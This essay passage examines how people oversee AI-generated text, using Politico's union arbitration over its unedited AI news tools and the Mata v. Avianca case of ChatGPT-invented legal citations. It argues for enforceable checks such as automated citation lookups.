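The managers who write an internal rule can also waive it. At Politico, an American political news organisation, the journalists' union had part of such a rule in its contract, ratified in 2024. The contract requires 60 days' notice and negotiations before the company introduces AI tools that could materially change people's jobs. It also requires that AI used in newsgathering have human oversight and meet Politico's ethical standards.

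Politico introduced two tools without following these terms. Live Summaries produced running coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Report-Builder generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations of journalists' work. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and on 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in both cases.

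According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico ran live summaries near the top of its homepage with no human editing, and they contained factual errors. Reports from its Report-Builder tool also had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors". One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bans, and another passage credited political actions to the wrong person. The union alleged that Politico quietly removed these errors instead of publishing corrections, according to Talking Biz News. In 2026 Politico agreed to close Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

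Nearly all of this information comes from the union, which won and has an interest in making its victory sound large. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) also relies on the union for the findings. The outcome is still fairly clear.

The arbitrator accepted that AI is the better choice if speed matters more than accuracy, but held that these tools "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That is a reasonable response to the argument for speed. People who want to know what a candidate just said can watch the debate, so getting an unedited summary a few minutes earlier is of little use to them, and a politician's words are easy to misreport.

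The contract was a very slow way to withdraw permission, though. The ruling came fifteen months after the grievances, and the convention had lasted four days. The sixty-day notice period is probably the more useful clause. It is long enough for a checked trial, so a union could ask for the results before the period ends. The union could also ask for the error limit in writing. The Politico contract requires oversight but sets no error rate, so a company could comply by having someone glance at each text.

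Contracts like this protect readers only indirectly, and only where journalists have a union strong enough to negotiate one. Their advantage over an internal policy is that someone other than the product team can enforce them.

### Invented citations in court

The same reasoning should work wherever people rely on generated text, and court filings are a good test case. Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions. A language model can invent a decision, with a plausible name, court and date, but anyone with access to a legal database can check within a minute or two whether it exists.

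The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline in New York. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of these cases was real and believed its false answer. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Looking up six decisions, at two minutes each and $300 an hour, would have cost $10 per decision, or $60 in total. A lookup finds practically every invented decision, so d is close to 1. If one invented decision is enough to bring a $5,000 fine, the tolerance is $10 / $5,000, or 0.2%. Counting the harm to the client lowers it further, so a lawyer would need to be very sure of a model to skip the check.

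Yet lawyers still skip this check. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, and by the end of 2025 it contained several hundred. These lawyers had a professional duty to check, an easy way to do it and an opponent with good reason to look for mistakes, a combination few newsrooms have.

The formula gives the right answer here, but the answer has no effect if a busy person has to remember to do the check. A law firm could have software look up every citation and block the filing of any document with a citation it cannot find. A newsroom can hold stories with unmatched quotations in the same way. People can then spend their time on what the software cannot judge, such as whether a real decision supports the lawyer's argument.
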